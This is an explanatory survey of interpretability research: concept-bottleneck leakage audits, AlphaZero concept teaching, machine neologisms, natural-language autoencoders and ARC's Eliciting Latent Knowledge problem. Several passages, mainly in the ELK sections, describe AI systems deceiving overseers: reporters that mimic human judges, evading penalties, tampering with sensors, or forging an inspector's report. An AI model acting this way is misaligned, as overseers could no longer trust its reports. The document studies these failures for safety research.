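The leaky model in the AND example has a surplus of 25 percentage points. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that the measure does not apply to models with a side channel, because such models can legitimately exceed the limit. A surplus of zero is weak evidence that a model has no leakage, since errors in predicting the concepts can cancel out the gain from leakage. With all ten knee concepts, a predictor given the true values had an error of 0.16 and the joint bottleneck had 0.42, so there was no surplus, but Margeloiu and colleagues had found heavy leakage from the same kind of training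 when they used one concept at a time.

Rounding the scores can reveal leakage that the surplus does not show. The auditor replaces each score with 0 or 1, retrains the label predictor and checks whether accuracy drops. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applied this test to artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Models with graded scores were highly accurate, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Averaging many graded predictions did not have this effect, so the rounding has to come before any averaging. On real data, part of the drop may not come from leakage, because rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept. Rounding also does not remove information contained in the encoder's mistakes.

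To find which scores are responsible, the auditor can test each one for information its label should not reveal. Mahinpei and colleagues did this by using each score to predict the other concepts. This method requires labels for those concepts, so it cannot detect *U*. The auditor can avoid this limit by comparing cases that agree on the true value of every named concept. Among these cases, a pure score should not help predict the answer. In the AND example, the cases with *C* = 1 have scores of 0.90 and 0.95, and the difference predicts *Y* perfectly. The auditor needs only the true concepts and the correct answers for this test, but when there are many concepts, few cases may agree on all of them.

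If the model has a side channel, the auditor should next switch it off and break down the results by type of answer. Corrections are worth testing only after that, because the earlier results help explain their effects. The auditor should correct concepts one at a time, in orders that an overseer would plausibly use, and record the answer after each step. A good result shows that the model responds properly to the values people enter, but its own readings may still be poor, as the network trained without concept labels shows.

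A remaining gap calls for a search for the missing concept, and here the frustration score of Parisini and colleagues can indicate where to look. In symbols, *Z*_rl is the alignment between two named concepts, while *S*_rj and *S*_lj are their alignments with an unlabelled pattern *j* from the network, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

sign(*Z*_rl) ≠ sign(*S*_rj *S*_lj).

For example, if two named concepts oppose each other and their alignments with a pattern are −0.8 and −0.5, the pattern has a frustration of 0.4, the product of the two alignments. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest frustration over all the patterns, and the score for the list is the average over all pairs.

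The score weights directions by their effect on the answer. For any single input, this weighting leaves only one direction, and no contradiction can arise along one direction. Parisini and colleagues therefore average over many inputs for which the model is nearly undecided.

The score does not apply to the AND example, because it compares pairs of named concepts and that example has only one. But a high score identifies a particular pattern in the network and the two concepts that the pattern brings into conflict, which gives people something specific to examine and try to name.

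## Finding and naming what the named concepts leave out

People may still be able to learn a pattern that affects a network's answers but fits none of the named concepts. Chess coaches often teach by setting several puzzles that depend on the same idea, and pupils may find the right moves before they can describe the idea. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used puzzles this way to teach four grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero's network, where McGrath and colleagues had found many familiar ones.

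### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a network with a search. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and the search uses those estimates to play out possible continuations. The resulting tree contains the line of play AlphaZero prefers and many it rejects. If a concept influenced the choice, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along the rejected ones.

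Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights *v*, one for each activation in a layer of the network. To score a position, they multiply its activations *z* by the weights and add up the results, which gives *v* · *z*. They then look for the smallest weights under which the preferred line scores at least as high as a rejected line after every move:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for all *t* ≤ *T*.

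Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the preferred and the rejected line, and *T* is the length of the line. The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimising it sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version has to require the preferred line to score higher by some margin. The problem is convex, so standard algorithms can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

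As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a layer has three activations. At two successive steps, they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 5, 3) and (1, 6, 2) along a rejected one. The first activation is higher on the preferred line at both steps, so the weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the conditions. The third is lower at both steps, so (0, 0, −1) also works, and the comparison doesn't show which activation matters. A second rejected line, with activations (1, 5, 0) and (2, 4, 0), rules out the third activation but not the first. Schut and colleagues therefore compare each preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different depths.

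When a plan works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality so that the concept is weaker along the preferred line. The method finds only concepts that a weighted sum can express and assumes a single concept explains each plan.

### Keeping the concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors found this way describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. To find less familiar ideas, Schut and colleagues searched positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something about these positions late in its training.

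They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. They collected prototypes, which are positions that satisfy the concept's inequalities. For the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For concepts shown in the paper, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training to reach.

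As a control, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may be good training material in general as well as examples of one concept. The students also shared their design and early training with their teacher. In the owl experiment described earlier, language models with the same base could pass on a pattern that nobody could read, so a network's success does not show that people can learn what it learned.

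The remaining filter looked for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In the last layer of the network's main body, the human positions varied along 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's along 8,269. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the *k* main directions of each set:

novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions).

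If the errors were 0.30 and 0.20, for instance, the novelty would be 0.10. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Together the two filters left less than 2% of the candidates.

A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than recorded human games, but it does not show that no person has ever had the idea. Players may know a plan but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to known ones, such as the sacrifice of material, and still be new in the situations where it applies.

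### Teaching four world champions

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, as a baseline. In the second stage, which was unscored, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. They then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were.

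| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The fourth player's published gain of 6 percentage points fits a final score of 7 out of 16, so the 15 is probably a misprint. All four players improved. Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24, out of about 52 each time, where a correct answer means choosing AlphaZero's move.

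The 11 additional answers, spread over 13 concepts, average 0.85 puzzles per concept. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Scores change by whole numbers, and any set of changes that fits those counts and the total of 11 has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fair evidence of improvement but much weaker than it would be with the published standard error.

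The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers divided the puzzles between the stages at random, but with only four per stage, the later ones could easily have been less difficult. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less prone to it. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, as some of the student networks did, could have tested this, but the paper describes no such group. Each grandmaster also received different concepts, so the study can't separate how teachable a concept was from how well the player learned. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

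#### What the grandmasters learned

The method doesn't produce a written definition of a concept, and the researchers say any label would oversimplify. They describe one concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

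In one of these puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6, and have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king.

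Strong players know every element of these plans. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, since humans learn early to value material and king safety. They admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They measured how the concept relates to familiar ones and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links don't define it.

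The designer of a bottleneck can use such a concept before it has a name. The model can compute the concept's score as *v* · *z*, and the interface can show a set of puzzles instead of a label. It is less certain that an expert can then check the score, because the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after the lessons.

### Giving a machine's concept a word

Hewitt and colleagues would give a concept like this a new word even when people only partly understand it. They argue that researchers tend to assume too much when they use familiar labels. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked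 out.

They also think that ordinary use helps people settle on words with the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that it conveys very little. A list of every connection in a network would likewise be too detailed to help. Hewitt and colleagues point out that biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still do not understand the worm from the map alone.

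A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. To teach it a new word, researchers can add one more embedding *e* and leave the rest of the model unchanged. They then collect prompts *x*ᵢ that contain the new word, along with replies *y*ᵢ that show the intended effect, and adjust *e* to make those replies more probable:

minimise over *e*: −Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *e*).

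Hewitt and colleagues trained one word for the length of a reply and another for variety among replies, both human concepts they wanted the model to follow. They trained a third, "good_M", to capture what the model itself rates as a good reply. People can put this word in a prompt and examine what the model writes for evidence of its standards, without assuming that those standards match human ones.

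The examples determine what the new word means. If someone chooses replies because they are short, the word will mean something like "short", even if its embedding looks strange. To name a concept that people lack, researchers need examples chosen using the model's own activations or judgments, as with AlphaZero's puzzles.

#### Asking the model what the word means

Once a model can use a new word, researchers can ask it to define the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) calls this self-verbalization and reports an informal experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. The researchers trained a new word on one-sentence answers, so that the model replied in a single sentence when a prompt used the word to describe the answer wanted. They then asked the model for ten synonyms for the word, and it offered "lack".

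People would not normally use "lack" to mean "in one sentence", but the word had a real connection with the model's behaviour. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, a word that works for the model but makes little sense to people. The experiment concerns one word in one small model, and the underlying concept, a short answer, is familiar. Even so, it shows that one can't judge a model's explanation of a concept by whether it sounds right. An auditor could have rejected "lack" as nonsense even though it worked, or misunderstood a description of the model's state by reading "lack" in its ordinary sense.

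A word's meaning can also shift when developers train models further. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents learned to communicate in human language and were then trained to succeed at a task that did not reward normal language use. The agents could still use each other's messages, but the messages drifted away from ordinary language.

### Letting the model teach

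The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's lines but could not ask why their own moves were worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting future players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that language models should actively teach people how the models work. In agentic interpretability, a model holds an extended conversation with a person, keeps track of what that person understands and adapts its explanations accordingly.

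In their hypothetical chess example, a language model with AlphaZero's ability detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles for that player and answers questions about them. This could help with concepts that people can learn only in stages, since the best next example depends on what the learner already understands.

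The same flexibility makes the method hard to evaluate. Every conversation is different, and the person's replies help shape the explanation, so researchers can't simply repeat a conversation with someone else. Kim and colleagues think language models could stand in for people in some tests, but they still want to measure practical results, such as whether engineers find faults in a model sooner.

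Predicting the model's choices in new cases is a more direct test of whether someone has learned a concept, and the final stage of the grandmaster study worked this way. Suppose a medical model recommends early surgery for certain knees and teaches doctors the concept behind its choice. If the doctors could already predict 90% of its recommendations from bone spurs, scoring 90% again after the lesson wouldn't show that they had learned the concept. The test should use cases where bone spurs and the new concept lead to different recommendations. It should also include a comparison group that spends the same time discussing unrelated cases with the model, because doctors might improve just by becoming more familiar with the model.

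A good score shows that the doctors can predict the model in cases like the ones they saw, but not that the model described its own reasoning correctly. A false explanation can give the right predictions until a case arises where the true explanation predicts something different. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They consider direct inspection of the network more suitable for high-stakes uses. For future research, they suggest an untested combination of the two, in which researchers change a model's activations during the conversation and ask it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its account consistent with changes that the researchers control.

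### Turning activations into text

Teaching one concept at a time gives no estimate of how much remains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, work with the whole list of activations, *h*, at one point in a language model. One language model, the verbalizer, describes *h* in words. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original numbers from that description alone, producing *ĥ*. The researchers train the two together, rewarding them for making *ĥ* close to *h*.

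The text is therefore a bottleneck, and the quality of the reconstruction indicates how much information passes through it. A common measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is the *r*² of the AlphaZero probes calculated over the whole list of activations. The difference *h* − *ĥ* contains whatever the description misses.

This fraction can overstate or understate the share of the model's state that people can put into words. It can be too high because a hundred words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can encode about 1,560 bits, so training could turn the description into a code. The phrase "a sad letter about boats" might come to stand for a numerical pattern unrelated to boats, which the reconstructor could decode but a human reader could not. This is the same fault as leakage in a concept score, where 0.90 and 0.95 both mean "present" but lead to different answers.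 The fraction can be too low when the reconstruction is poor only because the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to describe something that a person could easily express.

Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions still read as plausible accounts of the model's state and become more informative as training goes on. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives reason for caution. It compares verbalizers started from sensible guesses about the activations with others started from deliberately bad guesses, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. A description counted as plausible if what it claimed was true of the text. Training raised plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7% for the verbalizers started from bad guesses, and lowered it from 21% to 7.6% for those started from sensible ones.

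In those experiments, rewarding reconstruction did little to correct false descriptions and made sensible ones worse. The paper leaves open whether this result holds at larger scale. If it does, the descriptions may be readable mostly because of the language model that produced the initial guesses.

An auditor could run the model with *ĥ* in place of *h* and count how many of its decisions change. This would show whether the information lost in the description affects the model's decisions, but not whether the words in the description mean what they appear to mean.

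### The words a model is ready to use

Researchers at Anthropic approached the question from the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. In simplified form, if *s*_w is the later score of word *w*, the lens relies on the derivatives

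∂*s*_w / ∂*h*,

which indicate which changes to the current activations *h* would raise that score. If the activations already point strongly in this direction for "France", the model is ready to use the word "France", whether or not it goes on to write it. The researchers call the set of all such patterns the J-space.

Guide Labs similarly named Steerling's discovered concepts from the words they promote, but did so at the model's last stage, by which point the model may already have made its decision. In their commentary on the J-space work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the J-space as occupying a band of intermediate layers. It can therefore expose content that the model uses before it settles on a reply. Gurnee and colleagues report that the model can report what is in the J-space, deliberately keep it there and use it for the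 unwritten intermediate steps of a problem. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

According to the company Apolo's blog summary of the research, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. But Anthropic reports that when its researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, the model lost its more complex forms of reasoning, though it still conversed normally. A small part of the variance can therefore have a large effect on decisions. This is another reason not to treat a fraction of variance as the share of a decision that people can understand.

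According to Anthropic, fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts do not involve the J-space. An auditor therefore has some hope of finding, in words, the steps a medical model works through to choose a treatment, but if the model recognises the right treatment immediately, the choice may happen outside the J-space. Nobody knows which kind of processing would matter more in a superhuman system. AlphaGo's famous 37th move may have come from recognising a pattern, and a decision of that sort would be harder to find by examining the J-space.

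The lens also connects patterns only to words already in the model's vocabulary, so a concept without a word could appear only as a mixture of other words, or not at all. The model may also use a word differently than people do, so a pattern that promotes "lack" might have more to do with brevity than with absence. Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that even if people had complete access to a model's state, and the model sincerely tried to report all of it, there might still be distinctions for which people have no equivalent.

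### Working with a concept that has no name

Pierucci and colleagues propose studying a representation even when naming it fails. They separate designation, which specifies which internal structure is being studied, from interpretation, which expresses in human terms what that structure distinguishes. Designation requires only an identifier. A lab might call a pattern R-17 and record how to locate it, just as astronomers catalogue an object by its position before they know what kind of object it is.

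A researcher following their proposal would begin with patterns that recur across many prompts and datasets, without asking what they mean. The researcher would then change R-17 and measure a consequence defined in advance. This can be something ordinary, such as a refusal, or something odd, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". Removing a pattern takes care, because setting its activations to zero doesn't necessarily represent its absence. If R-17 normally varies between 4 and 6, zero would put the model in a state it never otherwise enters, and the resulting damage could look like evidence that R-17 matters. A typical value from comparable cases is a safer replacement.

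Almost any large disturbance will change what a language model writes, so the researcher also needs controls. Pierucci and colleagues recommend random changes of the same size, checks that the model still writes fluently, and repetition in different contexts. They also recommend testing the effect on data not used to find the pattern, because a search through thousands of patterns and outcomes will turn up some striking coincidences.

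To weigh the results, they suggest comparing two statistical models with a Bayes factor,

BF₁₀ = *P*(*D* | *H*₁) / *P*(*D* | *H*₀).

*D* is the data from the interventions. Under *H*₀, context and general disturbance account for all the changes, while *H*₁ adds an effect specific to R-17. If the data had a probability of 0.06 under *H*₁ and 0.01 under *H*₀, the Bayes factor would be 6, so the data would multiply the odds in favour of a specific effect by 6. The Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the effect, which the researcher has to estimate separately.

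Researchers can also map how the pattern relates to others, such as which patterns lie close to it and which inputs activate them together. Pierucci and colleagues regard a candidate as stronger if different methods find the same structure. If one interpreter calls R-17 "urgency", another "risk" and a third "old age", but it changes the same recommendations every time, the problem is probably the labels. The protocol is still a proposal.

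If it worked, a hospital could use R-17 without understanding it. Suppose the pattern is strongly active in 3% of cases, and replacing it with a typical value changes the recommended treatment in half of those. The hospital could send every case in that 3% to a second doctor, or block the pattern and compare how patients fare. It could also check whether a new version of the model has a pattern with the same effects, although retraining may have moved or split it. These measures require only a reliable way to find and change R-17.

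However, the hospital would not know why the recommendations change. R-17 might respond to an early sign of disease that doctors have overlooked, in which case blocking it would harm patients. Or it might respond to signs that a treatment will look good in the records. Either explanation could fit the activations and effects seen in the tested cases, so the hospital couldn't predict what R-17 would do in a new kind of case. The hospital also wouldn't know how many other such patterns the model uses.

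## Checking that a label means what the model represents

After naming a pattern in a network, people still have to check that the name fits. A score labelled "patient's health", for instance, might track only what a doctor would conclude from the patient's records. Alignment researchers have studied this difficulty as two related problems. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it knows. Ontology identification means finding the parts of a model's ontology that correspond to the things people care about.

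### Goals in an outdated ontology

Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, and the goal would then be undefined. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Programmers could avoid it by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes, but then the agent might best achieve the goal by manipulating its sensors.

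De Blanc's own approach is to translate the goal. If *U* assigns a value to every state in the old model, and *φ* converts states of the new model into probabilities over states of the old one, the agent can value a new state *s* at the average of *U* over *φ*(*s*). To find *φ*, the method looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. For every action, translating a state into old terms, applying the action there and translating back should give nearly the same result as applying the action in the new model:

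*φ*⁻¹ *T*₀ *φ* ≈ *T*₁,

where *T*₀ and *T*₁ describe the effect of the action in the old and new models. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matches each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end keeps a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

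The example is easy partly because the agent can see when it is at either end, so its sensors identify the same goal location in both models. If the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether the middle square should count. The method also needs both models written out in full, and de Blanc acknowledges that it is impractical for large models.

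Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) uses a goal that seems to have an exact definition. An agent with almost unlimited computing power has to make as much diamond as it can, where diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, distinguishes two reasons why this goal is still hard to specify. The programmers may be wrong about what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know exactly what it is but be unable to find it in the agent's model.

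The page's example of the first difficulty is an agent that can only consider universes made of indivisible atoms. Carbon is "type 6" in its model, and its goal counts type-6 objects bonded to four others. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside the computer and no longer cares about our universe.

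An auditor of a neural network is more likely to meet the second difficulty. According to Arbital, an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. A developer who had located "diamond" in one version of a network would then have to find it again in the next. Discovering smaller parts can also create borderline cases. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The answer depends on what the agent's makers wanted diamonds for.

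John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis gave a reason to expect shared concepts, applied the same problem to people's values in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People care about things they infer, such as whether a stranger is happy, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Let *X* be these inferred things and *u*(*X*) be how good they make the world by a person's standards. The person can act only on an estimate, E[*u*(*X*)], but wants *u*(*X*) itself to be high.

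Suppose a system learns from the estimate by showing people pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where they see news of a massacre but miss the massacres that nobody reported, so the system may learn to prefer massacres that stay out of the news. To optimise *u*(*X*) instead, the system has to find what *X* corresponds to in the world or in its own model. "Tree" corresponds to a pattern that recurs in many places and that a very different mind could detect. "Ghost" probably corresponds to nothing, so it is unclear what would fulfil a wish for ghosts to be happy. Wentworth concludes that the system will predict badly if it uses the human model of the world, but that a better model may not contain the things people care about.

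### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned these questions into a training problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group. The report's central example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond.

One part of the system, the predictor, receives video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Such a sequence might keep thieves out, or it might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video looks equally good in each case.

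However, to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the picture in front of the lens. ARC therefore wants to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it also answers correctly in cases where they are not sure.

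ARC asks what the reporter might learn if both the predictor and its human judges reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables in which each one has a probability that depends on some of the others. People's variables might include "where the diamond is", while the predictor might have one variable for what is at each point in space. In that case, two quite different reporters could fit the training data:

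direct translator: answer = *q*(*t*(*z*)),

human simulator: answer = *q*(*h*(*v*)).

Here *z* is what the predictor has inferred about the whole situation, and *t* translates it into human variables. The variable *v* contains only the actions and the video, and *h* calculates what a person would conclude from them. In both reporters, *q* reads off the answer. When a thief has covered the camera with a convincing picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

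If people label every training case correctly, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the translator. If people make mistakes, the simulator fits better because it reproduces them.

### Giving the judges more knowledge

ARC first considers getting better labels by asking a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software faults that a person could think of. The operator exploits fault 9, while an observer checks only faults 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, so training penalises it.

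But the operator still thinks in human terms. A reporter that used the human model of the world and checked all 100 faults could do better than any single observer. It would match every label the operator provides and still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

People could then use AI systems to extend their own knowledge and eventually learn about the transistors too. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as intended. But nobody has shown that science, even when AI automates it, can find everything that gradient descent, the usual training procedure for networks, finds with the same amount of computation. ARC compares a network that predicts the shapes of proteins with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. ARC wants a method that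 needs only a little more computation than an ordinary system, so it has to consider a reporter that simulates people who have learned as much as that computation allows, and that still misses whatever they have not learned.

The third proposal, imitative generalization, uses gradient descent to improve the human model directly. It searches over changes that people could make to their picture of the world, learns what they would predict after adopting each change, and selects the one that leads to the best predictions. People who adopted that change could know as much as the predictor does and could use that knowledge to label the difficult cases.

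This works if the new model adds facts about transistors and leaves the meaning of "diamond" unchanged. In the worst case, the model that predicts best has no variable for diamonds. People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to answer a question about the diamond. The model might instead have a variable called "diamond" that means something different. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that this may be worse, because people might not notice.

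### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, a designer might make the human simulator harder to learn by penalizing size, since it has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the penalty could end up favoring the simulator, because a translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. In a sufficiently large and unfamiliar predictor, even finding the variables relevant to one diamond could take a more complicated program than imitating a person.

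A penalty on computing time is more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, and the translator can reuse that computation, whereas the simulator must run inference in the human model from the start. The penalty works only if the training cases require enough inference to make imitation slow. ARC could not rule out that someone might construct such a dataset.

ARC also considered penalising reporters that wait for the final video. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but a simulator presumably has to wait until the predictor has represented what people will see. In the counterexample, a thief disables the camera first and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the predictor can represent that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the thief will take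 it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point is faster than an honest one.

A translator must fit one particular predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces videos, so training could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A dishonest reporter could escape this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for all but one. The check is simple if that predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied the same few laws of physics to a vast number of atoms.

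Comparing answers across cases might expose some simulators. For example, if two thefts are nearly identical but the thief left a visible clue in only one, a reporter that mentions only the theft with the clue would look suspicious. None of the penalties satisfied ARC in the worst case. ARC rejects a method if it can imagine a single case where the method fails, however unlikely, so its report does not show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

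### What ARC fears most

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways a model's ontology could differ from ours. The familiar one is a change in fundamental physics, where people think of solid objects and the model represents atoms, or people think of particles and the model represents vibrating strings. They consider this a useful source of examples but unlikely to be a problem. They expect a translation to be fairly easy to find in such cases, and scientists are good at explaining familiar structures in terms of newly discovered ones.

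A model could also use higher-level ideas than ours. It might forecast events over many years from principles about culture that never refer to what any individual wants or believes. One could still derive predictions about individuals from these principles, including what they would say. It would then be hard to tell whether the model's statements expressed its own understanding or imitated what people would say.

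ARC is by far most worried about a messier mismatch, in which the model's useful patterns are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not look like concepts to us at all. The model's beliefs about the world might be tangled up with its habits of reasoning, or it might work directly from many correlations with no hierarchy. ARC gives the example of large language models, inside which researchers recognise some structures and fail to recognise many others. ARC also thinks it plausible that these models mostly use human concepts that researchers have not yet found.

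If the model divides everything differently, as in this last kind of mismatch, each familiar label may fit most cases but fail in some. Someone designing a bottleneck may then be unable to fix the vocabulary just by adding missing words.

### The same problem in a concept bottleneck

The SmartVault's reporter resembles a concept unit in a bottleneck, because both take in a network's internal calculations and both learn from labels assigned by people. It is reasonable to infer that a concept unit may also learn to simulate its annotators, though the ELK report does not show this.

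Suppose a bottleneck for the vault has a unit called "diamond present", and annotators label 10,000 cases from the video. In 100 of them, somebody has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera so that no annotator can tell. The annotators label the other 9,900 correctly. The table compares a unit that simulates the annotators with one that translates what the network represents.

| | Simulating unit | Translating unit |
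|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the annotators | 100% | 99% |
| Hidden thefts flagged | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Agreement with what is in the vault | 99% | 100% |

Anyone who chose between the units by their accuracy on the labels would pick the worse one, and training would also favor it. By the usual measure, a unit that gives the diamond a 1% chance of being there when the label is "present" has an error of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. The translating unit would have this error in each of the 100 hidden thefts, and training could reduce it by making the unit's answers more like the annotators'.

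If the annotators know which cases are doubtful, leaving those cases out of the training data removes that pressure, and the two units tie at 9,900 out of 9,900. But the hidden thefts in this example do not look doubtful.

The checks for leakage could even favour the simulating unit, because in practice an auditor compares each score with the annotators' labels. Among cases labelled "present", the translating unit's score is low for the 100 hidden thefts and high for the rest. If the model's final answer is the amount an insurer will have to pay, this difference helps to predict it, so the test would count it as leakage. A penalty that forced the score to depend only on the label would remove the only signal that the diamond was gone. Corrections have the same defect, because an expert who watched the video would wrongly change the translating unit's score in all 100 thefts.

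The best safeguard is to obtain some labels by a separate method that the system cannot influence. If auditors opened the vault in 500 cases chosen at random, they would find about five hidden thefts on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. They could then see which unit had flagged the thefts. In medicine, the equivalent might be a biopsy or a follow-up after several years. ARC deliberately considers the case where no such method is available, because a sufficiently capable system could keep an inspector out of the vault and forge the inspector's report.

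The problem remains when the vocabulary is extracted from the network. A person might name a pattern "diamond present" after looking at the cases where it is most active, but they would still be judging those cases from the video.

### Would people recognise the right translation?

The worst case is less hopeless than it may seem, because researchers could study the model itself instead of having to discover its ontology from nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the program that runs our universe, along with a viewer that shows us walking around in it. Working out the program's rules through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but with the program in hand, people might find out in a few years which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. The right correspondence might then seem obvious because it would make sense of so many things at once.

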